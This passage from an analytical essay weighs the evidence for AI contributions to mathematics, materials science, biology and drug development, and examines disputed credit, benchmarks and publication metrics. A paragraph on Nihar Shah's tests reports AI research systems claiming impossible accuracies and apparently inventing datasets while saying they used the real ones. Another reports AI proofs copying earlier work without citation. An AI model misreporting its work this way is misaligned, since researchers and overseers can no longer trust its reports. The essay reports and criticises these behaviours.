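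GPT-5's work was still useful, because a mathematician who has an old proof doesn't need to look for a new one. But the announcement described a literature search as a discovery. Whether a problem is considered open depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for a solution, and for an obscure problem, one person may have searched for only an afternoon.

By 2026 this explanation no longer accounted for the best results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dated from 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the proof's main technique and disproved another major conjecture a week later. Specialists would hardly have needed the model's proof if they had already had the technique in usable form.

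A newly solved problem shows what a system can do, but not that its predecessor couldn't have solved it. Perhaps nobody had tried the older models on the problem, or nobody had tried them often enough. Mowshowitz quotes a user whose agents, running on models already on sale, had solved some of the October problems beforehand.

### Credit

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely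 generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

A statement this precise is very useful for measurement, but it depended entirely on the three researchers' honesty. If they had said nothing, the algorithm would have counted as human work. Counts of problems solved by AI may therefore be too low or too high, since researchers protecting their careers may underreport AI's contributions and companies selling models may overstate them.

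The Navier–Stokes result led to a much angrier dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had also been working on the problem. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies the allegations, and the public evidence doesn't settle them.

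Even if OpenAI's account is right, the timing affects how much the result counts for. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it had its model attempt the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. If Anthropic had solved Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's contribution was to make a solution public somewhat sooner than it would otherwise have been. The proof, which reportedly took OpenAI's model 88 hours, would still be strong evidence of ability if the model found it without help.

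Complaints about credit also arise when no rival is involved. In August OpenAI published ten results by an early version of Astra and said the computing for all ten cost about $2,000. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. A missing citation makes the AI's share of the achievement look larger than it was, though it doesn't make the proof wrong.

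The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematician at Rutgers, developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. On that view, the model mainly supplied an enormous amount of skilled labour that nobody else was willing or able to provide. That is a contribution to research, perhaps a very large one, since many promising programmes in mathematics have stopped for lack of people.

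### Importance

Three of the most famous AI results are important in quite different ways.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, so a proof makes them all unconditional. But most mathematicians already believed it, and they can't easily extract new methods for other problems from 17 million lines of code.

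The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Roughly, the question is whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. An internal Anthropic model found an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports that the paper, posted on 2 December, is only five pages long. Few people outside the field will use the answer, but specialists can read the construction and try it on other questions.

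The exponent of matrix multiplication looks the most practical, because multiplying tables of numbers is much of what AI chips do. The exponent describes how fast the work grows as the tables get larger. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n tables. Decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 2.25. In November the company added a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

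For tables with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but these figures leave out a constant factor. If the new method needs a million times n^2.25 steps, it is a thousand times slower than the school method at this size and only catches up at 100 million rows. The theorem answers a central question in computer science, but according to Mowshowitz's post, nobody had found a case where the new method was faster in practice.

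A problem's fame is therefore a poor guide to how useful its solution will be. Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. In an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medalists argued more generally that companies that use open problems to test their models may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians signed the letter. The follow-up to the unit distance result is a counterexample to the strongest version of this criticism, but mathematicians do learn less from a proof they can't read.

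### Scarcity

In a blog post of 25 November, Aaronson discussed another recent result, Yupan Liu's AI-assisted proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE, which settles how powerful two-message quantum interactive proofs are. Aaronson thought it would have been a top result of 2025, but he had almost forgotten it days after it appeared.

Before 2026, AI was very unlikely to solve a major open problem unless it had become capable of serious research, so a single solution would have been strong evidence of that capability. Several hundred solutions have since established it. Another one, however deep the theorem, is now informative mainly if it comes from a cheaper system or from a field where AI had been failing.

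The same change affects human researchers, because a hard theorem used to be good evidence of its author's mathematical ability. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now limits authors to five submissions. Readers are also scarce. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October papers "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Counting solved problems gives equal weight to a result nobody has understood and one a whole field is using.

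### Problems chosen in advance

Most of the results so far became public because somebody chose to announce them. The First Proof project removes this selection because its organisers report every attempt. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own research whose answers they have found but not published, so the systems can't look them up.

In First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, teams ran their own systems and nobody formally graded the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shows why grading was necessary. The company thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, and it had initially believed that another was correct before it turned out to be wrong.

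In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves on the ten problems in the second batch (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean any one system scored 70%, because different systems succeeded on different problems.

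The contributors also recorded how hard they had found the problems, which is rare and valuable information:

| Problem | Human effort | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | No system made substantial progress |
| Random processes | Four to five weeks for a group of three | One system found a correct and different proof |
| Discrete geometry | About four years, off and on, for a closely related conjecture | Three systems adapted the published proof of that conjecture |

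The time mathematicians had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of how well the AI systems did on it. Larry Guth of MIT had needed a few days of full-time work for the geometry problem that no system solved, while no system spent more than $642 on the random-process problem that had occupied three mathematicians for a month. This is a problem for measures such as METR's time horizon. The systems did best where a similar result already existed. Some of the discrete geometry proofs followed the earlier paper almost line by line, including its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues said that a human who did this would be accused of plagiarism.

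The third batch, in October, tested five systems on ten new problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores. ProofCouncil, academic software that coordinates several calls to commercial models, solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The other three systems solved four, three and none.

Nine out of ten is a remarkable score, but it doesn't show that AI outperforms mathematicians. The organisers accept only problems that their contributors have solved, so humans score ten out of ten by construction. However, each contributor answered one question in their own speciality, often over weeks. A fair comparison would give other specialists the same problems and 24 hours, and probably no individual could solve nine problems from such different fields in that time. The selection of problems also biases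 the score in both directions. The second batch excluded questions with proofs longer than eight pages, which favours AI systems, but the organisers also dropped two candidate problems after AI tools found an easy route to the answer, which makes the remaining set harder for AI systems.

Drawing problems at random also prevents selection. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave 200 conjectures from recent papers to OpenAI models in up to three rounds, using a stronger model each time. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Of these, 84% survived a second AI check, covering slightly over half of the 200 conjectures. The median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the round. At those prices, the whole experiment would have cost around $400, or about $4 per surviving solution, although a few long runs could have raised the true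 total.

This hit rate is more than five times that of OpenAI's October release, mostly because the problems were different. The conjectures were only months old, and few people besides their authors had worked on them. Some were not stated as their authors intended. One "counterexample" was the trivial group, which is so simple that the authors had probably excluded it without saying so. In the first two rounds, about 60% of the surviving counterexamples would have been on a specialist's standard list of things to try. No human expert checked the solutions, so the true hit rate could be well below half. Still, the experiment suggests that a large share of the conjectures in new papers could be settled with a few dollars' worth of computing.

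Epoch AI has published FrontierMath: Open Problems, a fixed list of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A program can check proposed answers to all of them. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), its editorial board of mathematicians sorted the problems by significance. By August 2026, AI systems had solved two. Because the list was public before either solution, nobody can drop the unsolved problems unnoticed. Solving one problem in the top tier is also more significant than solving several in the bottom tier.

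### Research without a proof checker

An AI company insider quoted in The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* calls it an "existential" question whether success in mathematics predicts success in other research.

Optimists think the ability is general. OpenAI didn't build a separate system for each branch of mathematics, and its model mostly worked from one fixed prompt. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, cites the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that large general systems eventually outperform specialised ones. Some early evidence suggests that training in one science helps in other areas. A team led by Yong Liu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on questions about protein folding, and the model also improved at spatial and general reasoning.

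A pessimistic reading of AI's success in mathematics is that current training methods work best there. Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise correct answers, and a proof checker provides one that takes little computation. The problems are also specified in advance. *First Proof* (2026) describes its questions as testing only the final and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the concepts are already in place. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or definitions. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that had no score to improve, and graders rejected the papers the agents wrote.

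Both answers could be partly right. The skill of carrying a long argument through to the end probably transfers, since it doesn't depend on the subject, but the ease of rejecting failures doesn't. A model that solves 9% of its problems is extremely useful if a computer can discard the other 91%. If a person had to spend a day examining each of 4,000 plausible answers, finding the 372 good ones would take about 11 days of expert time apiece. First Proof's referees found that AI proofs often treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, a fault that tired readers tend to miss.

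A system's performance without a checker depends heavily on whether it can detect its own failures. First Proof's third batch begins to measure this by scoring each problem from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank answer. One system, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right.

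## Discoveries in the laboratory sciences

Because biology, chemistry and materials science have no proof checker, a claimed discovery has to pass a series of slower tests, and most candidates fail one of them. Someone first proposes a candidate, such as a drug or a crystal, and checks that nobody has already described it. A laboratory then makes it and measures whether it behaves as predicted, and other laboratories repeat the measurement. Finally, often decades later, someone finds a use for it.

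AI has made proposing candidates far cheaper than any of the later steps. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 candidates a year, and an AI system takes over the work of proposing and ranking them:

| Step | Staff alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 200 | 20,000 |
| Apparently new | 100 | 8,000 |
| Tested | 50 | 50 |
| Worked in the first experiment | 10 | 15 |
| Held up in other laboratories | 6 | 9 |
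| Found a use | 2 | 3 |

With the system, the laboratory has 100 times as many proposals but makes only 1.5 times as many useful discoveries. It tests no more candidates than before, so the gain comes entirely from better ranking.

### Predicted crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, which the company called equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. GNoME proposes arrangements of atoms, and a physics calculation estimates the energy of each. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other known compounds. When DeepMind added the new crystals to the list of known compounds, about 380,000 of them were still stable.

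Scientists elsewhere had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted. That supports the accuracy of its calculations, but those structures would have been made without GNoME.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found very little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. Cheetham and Seshadri would call a compound a material only once it has a demonstrated function, and by that standard none of GNoME's many proposals counted as a new material.

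A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, went further and made its compounds. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning model identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, all of which they believed to be new.

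Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined each of A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable and that the predictions wrongly assigned every element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, different elements often share positions at random, and chemists already knew many of the targets in that disordered form. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person would analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

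In 2025, Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as a success for MatterGen, its system for designing materials, because a laboratory had made it and measured roughly the intended stiffness. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that it was a disordered compound known since the 1970s and included in MatterGen's training data. A-Lab and Microsoft's partners both made real substances, but if the critics are right, they were wrong to think no one had made them before.

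### An odd repeat in a virus

The novelty of the most publicised biological result of 2026 is also disputed. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented the first finding of the company's new biology laboratory. The system comes from phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

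Anthropic's biologists gave Claude one brief, to find new systems of this kind in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), they also supplied five examples of reverse transcriptases. The agents then wrote their own search software and worked without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks.

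Anthropic summarised the search as 950 agents working for 21 hours and narrowing 3,500 candidates to 20. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the technical report's exact figures as 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, 3,564 candidates and 19 reports for people to read. The agents were scoring families of partner genes, which sit next to an enzyme's gene and may work with it, though news reports often describe the 3,500 candidates as enzymes. The enzymes themselves came to about 200,000 groups. The output of the same search can therefore be counted as 200,000 enzyme groups, 19 leads or one announced discovery.

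That discovery came from a side investigation. An agent was reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that this is the most important part of the result. Ordinary software sorts DNA by features its programmers chose, so it misses oddities they didn't anticipate. Biologists can notice such oddities but can't read billions of sequences, so an agent that notices them too would remove a bottleneck.

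Yoon and colleagues named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The arrangement resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a similar array stores the guides that direct an enzyme to the site it cuts.

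In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that cells copy the array into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on an infected *Staphylococcus* bacterium, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA after 15 minutes. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something useless, so the array probably has a function, though nobody knows what it is.

### What the experiments had not reached

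Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism. The case for this is an analogy with the few known systems that share its combination of features, all of which cut, copy or paste DNA.

Outside biologists mostly found the work interesting but thought the analogy to CRISPR premature. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN, in an article republished by Scripps News, that the results neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain what is happening in the cell. Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology, quoted in Salon's *AI hype promises miracles. That's as risky as doomsday talk* (2026), sees a structural resemblance to CRISPR but no evidence of a functional one. Anthropic's team had not yet shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on the RNAs from the array. A negative result on either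 point would rule out much of what people hope for from ART.

The finding's value depends on how often such patterns turn out to matter. In TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR*, Bonnie Berger of MIT says that scientists find interesting patterns in sequences fairly often and that the bottleneck is working out their function. CRISPR took about 20 years to understand. Biologists first noticed its repeats in 1987, and a regulator first approved a drug based on it in 2023. If agents now find such patterns a hundred times as fast, unexplained patterns will accumulate much faster than explanations.

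The amount of human direction is also in dispute. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level instructions before the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. They chose a family of enzymes that had already led to useful tools, and they knew which of the 19 reports to take seriously. Choosing where to look and what to test takes a lot of expertise, even when the instructions are short. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real change, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data.

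### Who saw it first

Parts of ART had already been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 *Journal of Virology* article on a giant phage called MarsHill. That article described a reverse transcriptase of this type and a non-coding stretch of DNA next to it. Claude's claimed contribution was to recognise the repeats in such a stretch, connect them to the partner gene and propose that the repeats, the partner gene and the reverse transcriptase belong together.

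A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had made the same discovery. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he had advised, included them in a 2023 patent filing that listed him as a co-inventor. The group nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages that carry them. It says it identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic did, but it had not published this work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that he had been discussing the systems with Mestre for years.

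Mestre had also been using Claude for his research since 2023. He had shared with it drafts of his dissertation, a draft manuscript on the jumbotrons, and an analysis of the same *Staphylococcus* data that Anthropic's agents later used. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that appear to support this account. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user's conversations, and that its biologists could not access those conversations.

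Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it reached the model. He thinks it more likely that people with prior knowledge guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He is suspicious mainly because jumbotrons are rare and their repeats are hard to tell from random DNA, so he doubts that agents could have found them so quickly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's agents weren't looking for jumbotrons in particular, and a search through 200,000 groups of enzymes would probably have turned up something rare anyway. The overlap in the data is also less surprising than it looks, because the field has few suitable experiments and, as Mestre says, everyone in it does more or less the same things.

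If Anthropic's account is right, the finding is good evidence that agents can notice what specialists notice. Mestre's independent work would strengthen that evidence, because a human expert also thought the pattern worth years of study. But the agents added little if his group was about to publish anyway. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that, according to Amodei, a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. With several groups so close to the discovery, the agents may have brought it forward by months.

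Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of work because Mestre's is unpublished. A novelty check, by a person or an agent, can't find an unpublished dissertation. The agent that found ART did search the literature, and its answer was mostly right based on the public record.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

Two systems described in *Nature* in 2026 got further, because people tested their proposals in living cells. Robin, from FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer.

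FutureHouse's researchers chose the disease. Robin read the literature, proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs and an experiment to test them. People ran the experiment, and Robin analysed the data and suggested a second round. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. So far, it has made cells in a dish take up more debris, but only a clinical trial can show whether it protects anyone's sight.

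People also changed Robin's plan. A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay points out that Robin had proposed testing the drugs on cells taken directly from eye tissue, with the natural debris those cells clear away. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and artificial beads, which were quicker to get. This was sensible, but it means that people designed part of the experiment, based on their knowledge of what was practical.

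Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, compares them in simulated debates and improves the winners. In the version of the study that Google released in 2025, cancer specialists reviewed its suggestions and chose five drugs to test. Three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, slowed or killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then tested three less obvious candidates, and one, KIRA6, worked.

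Co-Scientist's three successes out of five are hard to interpret without a comparison. Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, and researchers have for years used specialised software to find new uses for old drugs. Google didn't test a set of drugs chosen by such software, or by the same specialists without Co-Scientist. If 40% of those drugs would have worked, the chance of exactly three successes in five is 23% if Co-Scientist's success rate is also 40%, and 31% if its rate is 70%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the result is very weak evidence that Co-Scientist is better. Testing fifty drugs from each source in the same way would show much more reliably whether it is.

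The same comment on Blekhman's essay suggests checking Robin more cheaply by testing a few of its lower-ranked drug candidates alongside the top ones. If the lower-ranked drugs worked just as often, the ranking would not be helping to find drugs that work. This matters more as the number of proposals grows, because the ranking then determines which ones reach a laboratory.

Another of Co-Scientist's early successes raised the same question as ART. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked his unpublished answer first among its hypotheses within two days. New Scientist later reported that the system had been given access to an earlier paper by his team that already contained a key part of the answer. The system still had to draw the right conclusion from the paper,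 but that was much less work than a decade of research.

### Six months in a day

Robin and Co-Scientist took hours to do work that Blekhman says would usually take a team weeks or months. That comparison covers reading, developing hypotheses and interpreting data, but not growing the cells or running the tests. One of Anthropic's examples shows that the choice of what to time can change a measured speedup by a factor of thousands.

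Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 received the raw instrument files from a contract laboratory's quality check of a chemical and returned finished results and a written report within 25 minutes. It reported the chemical's purity as 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

| Human baseline | Time | Claude's speed relative to it |
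|---|---|---|
| Wait for the laboratory's report | 4 days | about 230 times as fast |
| Typical time for a chemist to analyse a sample | 30–60 minutes | 1.2–2.4 times as fast |
| Hands-on work on one of the two measurements | about 2 minutes | less than a tenth as fast |

The first comparison is unfair to the laboratory, because its sample spent most of the four days waiting in a queue. The last is unfair to Claude, which did more than those two minutes of processing.

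The claim that Kosmos can do six months of research in a day has a similar weakness. The estimate came from early users, who had no timed human run to compare it with. They also supplied the question and the data, so the estimate excludes the experiments that produced the data, which are often the slowest part of biology. People estimating how long a finished analysis would have taken may also include every dead end the system explored, even if they would have avoided most of them.

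Unfortunately, Kosmos's reports are also least accurate in their interpretations, which are the closest thing in them to discoveries. The experts judged 79.4% of all statements accurate, including about 86% of those about data analysis and 82% of those about the literature, but only 58% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. If a conclusion depends on three interpretations, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are accurate is about 20%.

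The developers presented seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three reproduced results that human researchers had already reached in preprints or unpublished manuscripts, which Kosmos did not consult during its runs. As with ART, these reproductions are useful evidence that the system reasons well, but they add nothing new to science. The other four discoveries were new, and further experiments are needed to find out how many are true.

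People who rely on such systems also have to check that the analysis really happened. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University describes tests of two other systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. One reported accuracies of 95% and even 100% on data that Shah's team had made too noisy for such scores to be possible. Both seem to have sometimes invented a dataset and reported using the real one. These are older systems, but a reader who sees only the final report could miss the same fault in a newer one. Shah recommends that journals inspect the code and the record of the whole process.

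### Proteins that bind

Protein design has a faster and more objective test. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and a laboratory can measure within weeks whether a newly designed protein attaches to its target.

Anthropic had two of its models design small binding proteins for 15 targets, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Anthropic calculated from a public database that the typical rate is 10% to 15%. Adaptyv concluded that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks.

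These results are much better evidence than a count of proposals, because outsiders tested the designs and reported the failures too, including that none of 90 designs bound to one bacterial protein with a smooth surface. However, most of the targets were standard and well studied, while the typical hit rate comes from whatever targets other groups chose. On one target from an Adaptyv competition, Claude Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants, but an open competition may attract many beginners.

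Claude relied on specialised protein-design programs that the field already uses, with up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips in a single session. An expert with the same programs and computing power might do equally well, though probably not in 48 hours and on that many targets at once. The same comparison is missing here as for Co-Scientist. If a simple script that ran the same programs reached 25%, Claude's contribution would mainly be convenience.

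Anthropic points out that small binding proteins are not a standard type of medicine, and that even for standard types, a strong binder is only the start of drug development.

### Drugs in clinical trials

Clinical trials are the most independent test that any AI discovery faces. Patients receive the drug or a placebo at random, and usually neither they nor their doctors know which. A regulator reviews the data. Phase 1 tests safety, typically in a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests whether it works in hundreds or thousands of patients.

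Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results up to 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%, which suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that the body tolerates. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded. This is close to the usual rate, but it is very weak evidence because so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

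Three later results each tested a different contribution by AI:

| Drug and disease | What AI contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, for a fatal scarring of the lungs | The target and the molecule | Encouraging phase 2a trial, published in 2025 |
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Help with designing the molecule | Success in phase 3, announced in December 2025 |
| REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain | The match between a known compound and the disease | Abandoned in 2025 after phase 2 |

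The drug rentosertib is the most complete test, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose which protein to block and to design the molecule that blocks it. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo had lost 20. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and it had only 71 patients in four groups, so the difference may shrink a great deal in a larger trial.

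Zasocitinib got further, but it is weaker evidence about AI. It blocks a protein called TYK2, and another company's drug had already treated psoriasis this way, so the hard biological question was settled before phase 3 began. Zasocitinib's designers also relied heavily on physics simulations, and some people would not call it an AI drug. The number of phase 3 successes for AI drugs therefore depends on the definition used.

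Recursion, a company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, picked the compound REC-994 because it made diseased cells look healthier. Early brain scans of patients seemed promising, but the improvement did not last with longer treatment.

Companies bias the success rate of AI drugs by choosing which ones enter trials. A cautious company that develops only drugs for well-understood targets will have more successes than one that works on diseases with no treatment, even if the second has better AI. Companies can also drop a weak drug between phases and cite strategic reasons, so that it never counts as a failure. A fairer measure would compare each AI drug with conventional drugs that began the same phase in the same year, for the same disease and with equally well-tested targets.

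Even if every AI-designed drug succeeded, the trial results would take years to appear. Insilico says it took 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for preclinical tests. That project began around 2019, but the phase 2a results appeared only in 2025. AI can't make patients enrol faster or shorten the time a disease takes to progress. Some companies are speeding up the steps before trials, but Blekhman found that AI was only part of how they do it. The start-up Capable announced in 2026 that it can go from designing a drug to experimental data within 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system uses AI to design drugs, and much of the time saved came from an in-house animal facility, experiments approved in advance and veterinarians on standby.

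Most trial results published so far concern drugs that companies designed with AI from about 2020. Even if the models of 2026 were far better at designing drugs, their drugs would have almost no phase 3 results yet, so the lack of such results is hardly evidence against them.

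## Publications, citations and expert review

Scientists usually judge one another by the papers they publish, the citations those papers receive and the opinions of expert reviewers. The same measures can serve as proxies for what AI contributes to research. They cover far more of science than proofs or drug trials do, and they are available sooner. But they depend on how people write, cite and review, and AI is changing all three.

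### Scientists who use AI publish more

Hao, Xu and colleagues made the largest count of this kind in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model flagged 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using AI. Its labels agreed well with expert labels on a sample.

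Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

Most of this AI was very different from the agents of 2026. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which classify data and recognise images. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the few years since language models became common, but they call this part of their analysis preliminary.

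The gap between users and non-users may also not be an effect of AI. Scientists who take up a new method may already have more money, more data or more ambition. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users, which they take as a sign that AI contributes to it. They acknowledge that they cannot fully identify the cause. Scientists with the same early record may later work in very different laboratories.

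The way researchers classify scientists can by itself create a gap in output between AI users and non-users. Suppose scientists count as AI users if they have written at least one paper that uses AI, and each paper has a 1% chance of using it. Half of all scientists write 10 papers in their careers, and the other half write 100. About 10% of the first group and 63% of the second will then count as AI users. The average AI user will have written 88 papers and the average non-user 36, a ratio of almost 2.5, even though AI had no effect on how much anyone wrote. A threefold gap is therefore weak evidence that AI triples anyone's output.

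Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, drew samples, and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for conventional ones. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same conventional paper. Their best explanation is that AI users concentrate on topics with plentiful data. If so, some of the extra papers overlap, and counting papers would overstate how much AI adds to knowledge.

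However, AI doesn't always narrow research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with no known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. The study is better evidence of cause and effect because it compares proteins that gained different amounts from AlphaFold, rather than scientists who chose different tools. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had moved to the newly predicted proteins, and laboratories continued to determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate.

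### When papers become cheap to write

A paper used to take months of work, so its existence was evidence that somebody thought the result was worth the effort. It is weaker evidence when an AI system can write a paper in an afternoon.

STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The public list for 2027 contains 1,665 papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions also rose by 50% and 66% at two related conferences, and those to ICLR, a machine learning conference, grew from 12,000 in 2025 to 20,000 in 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

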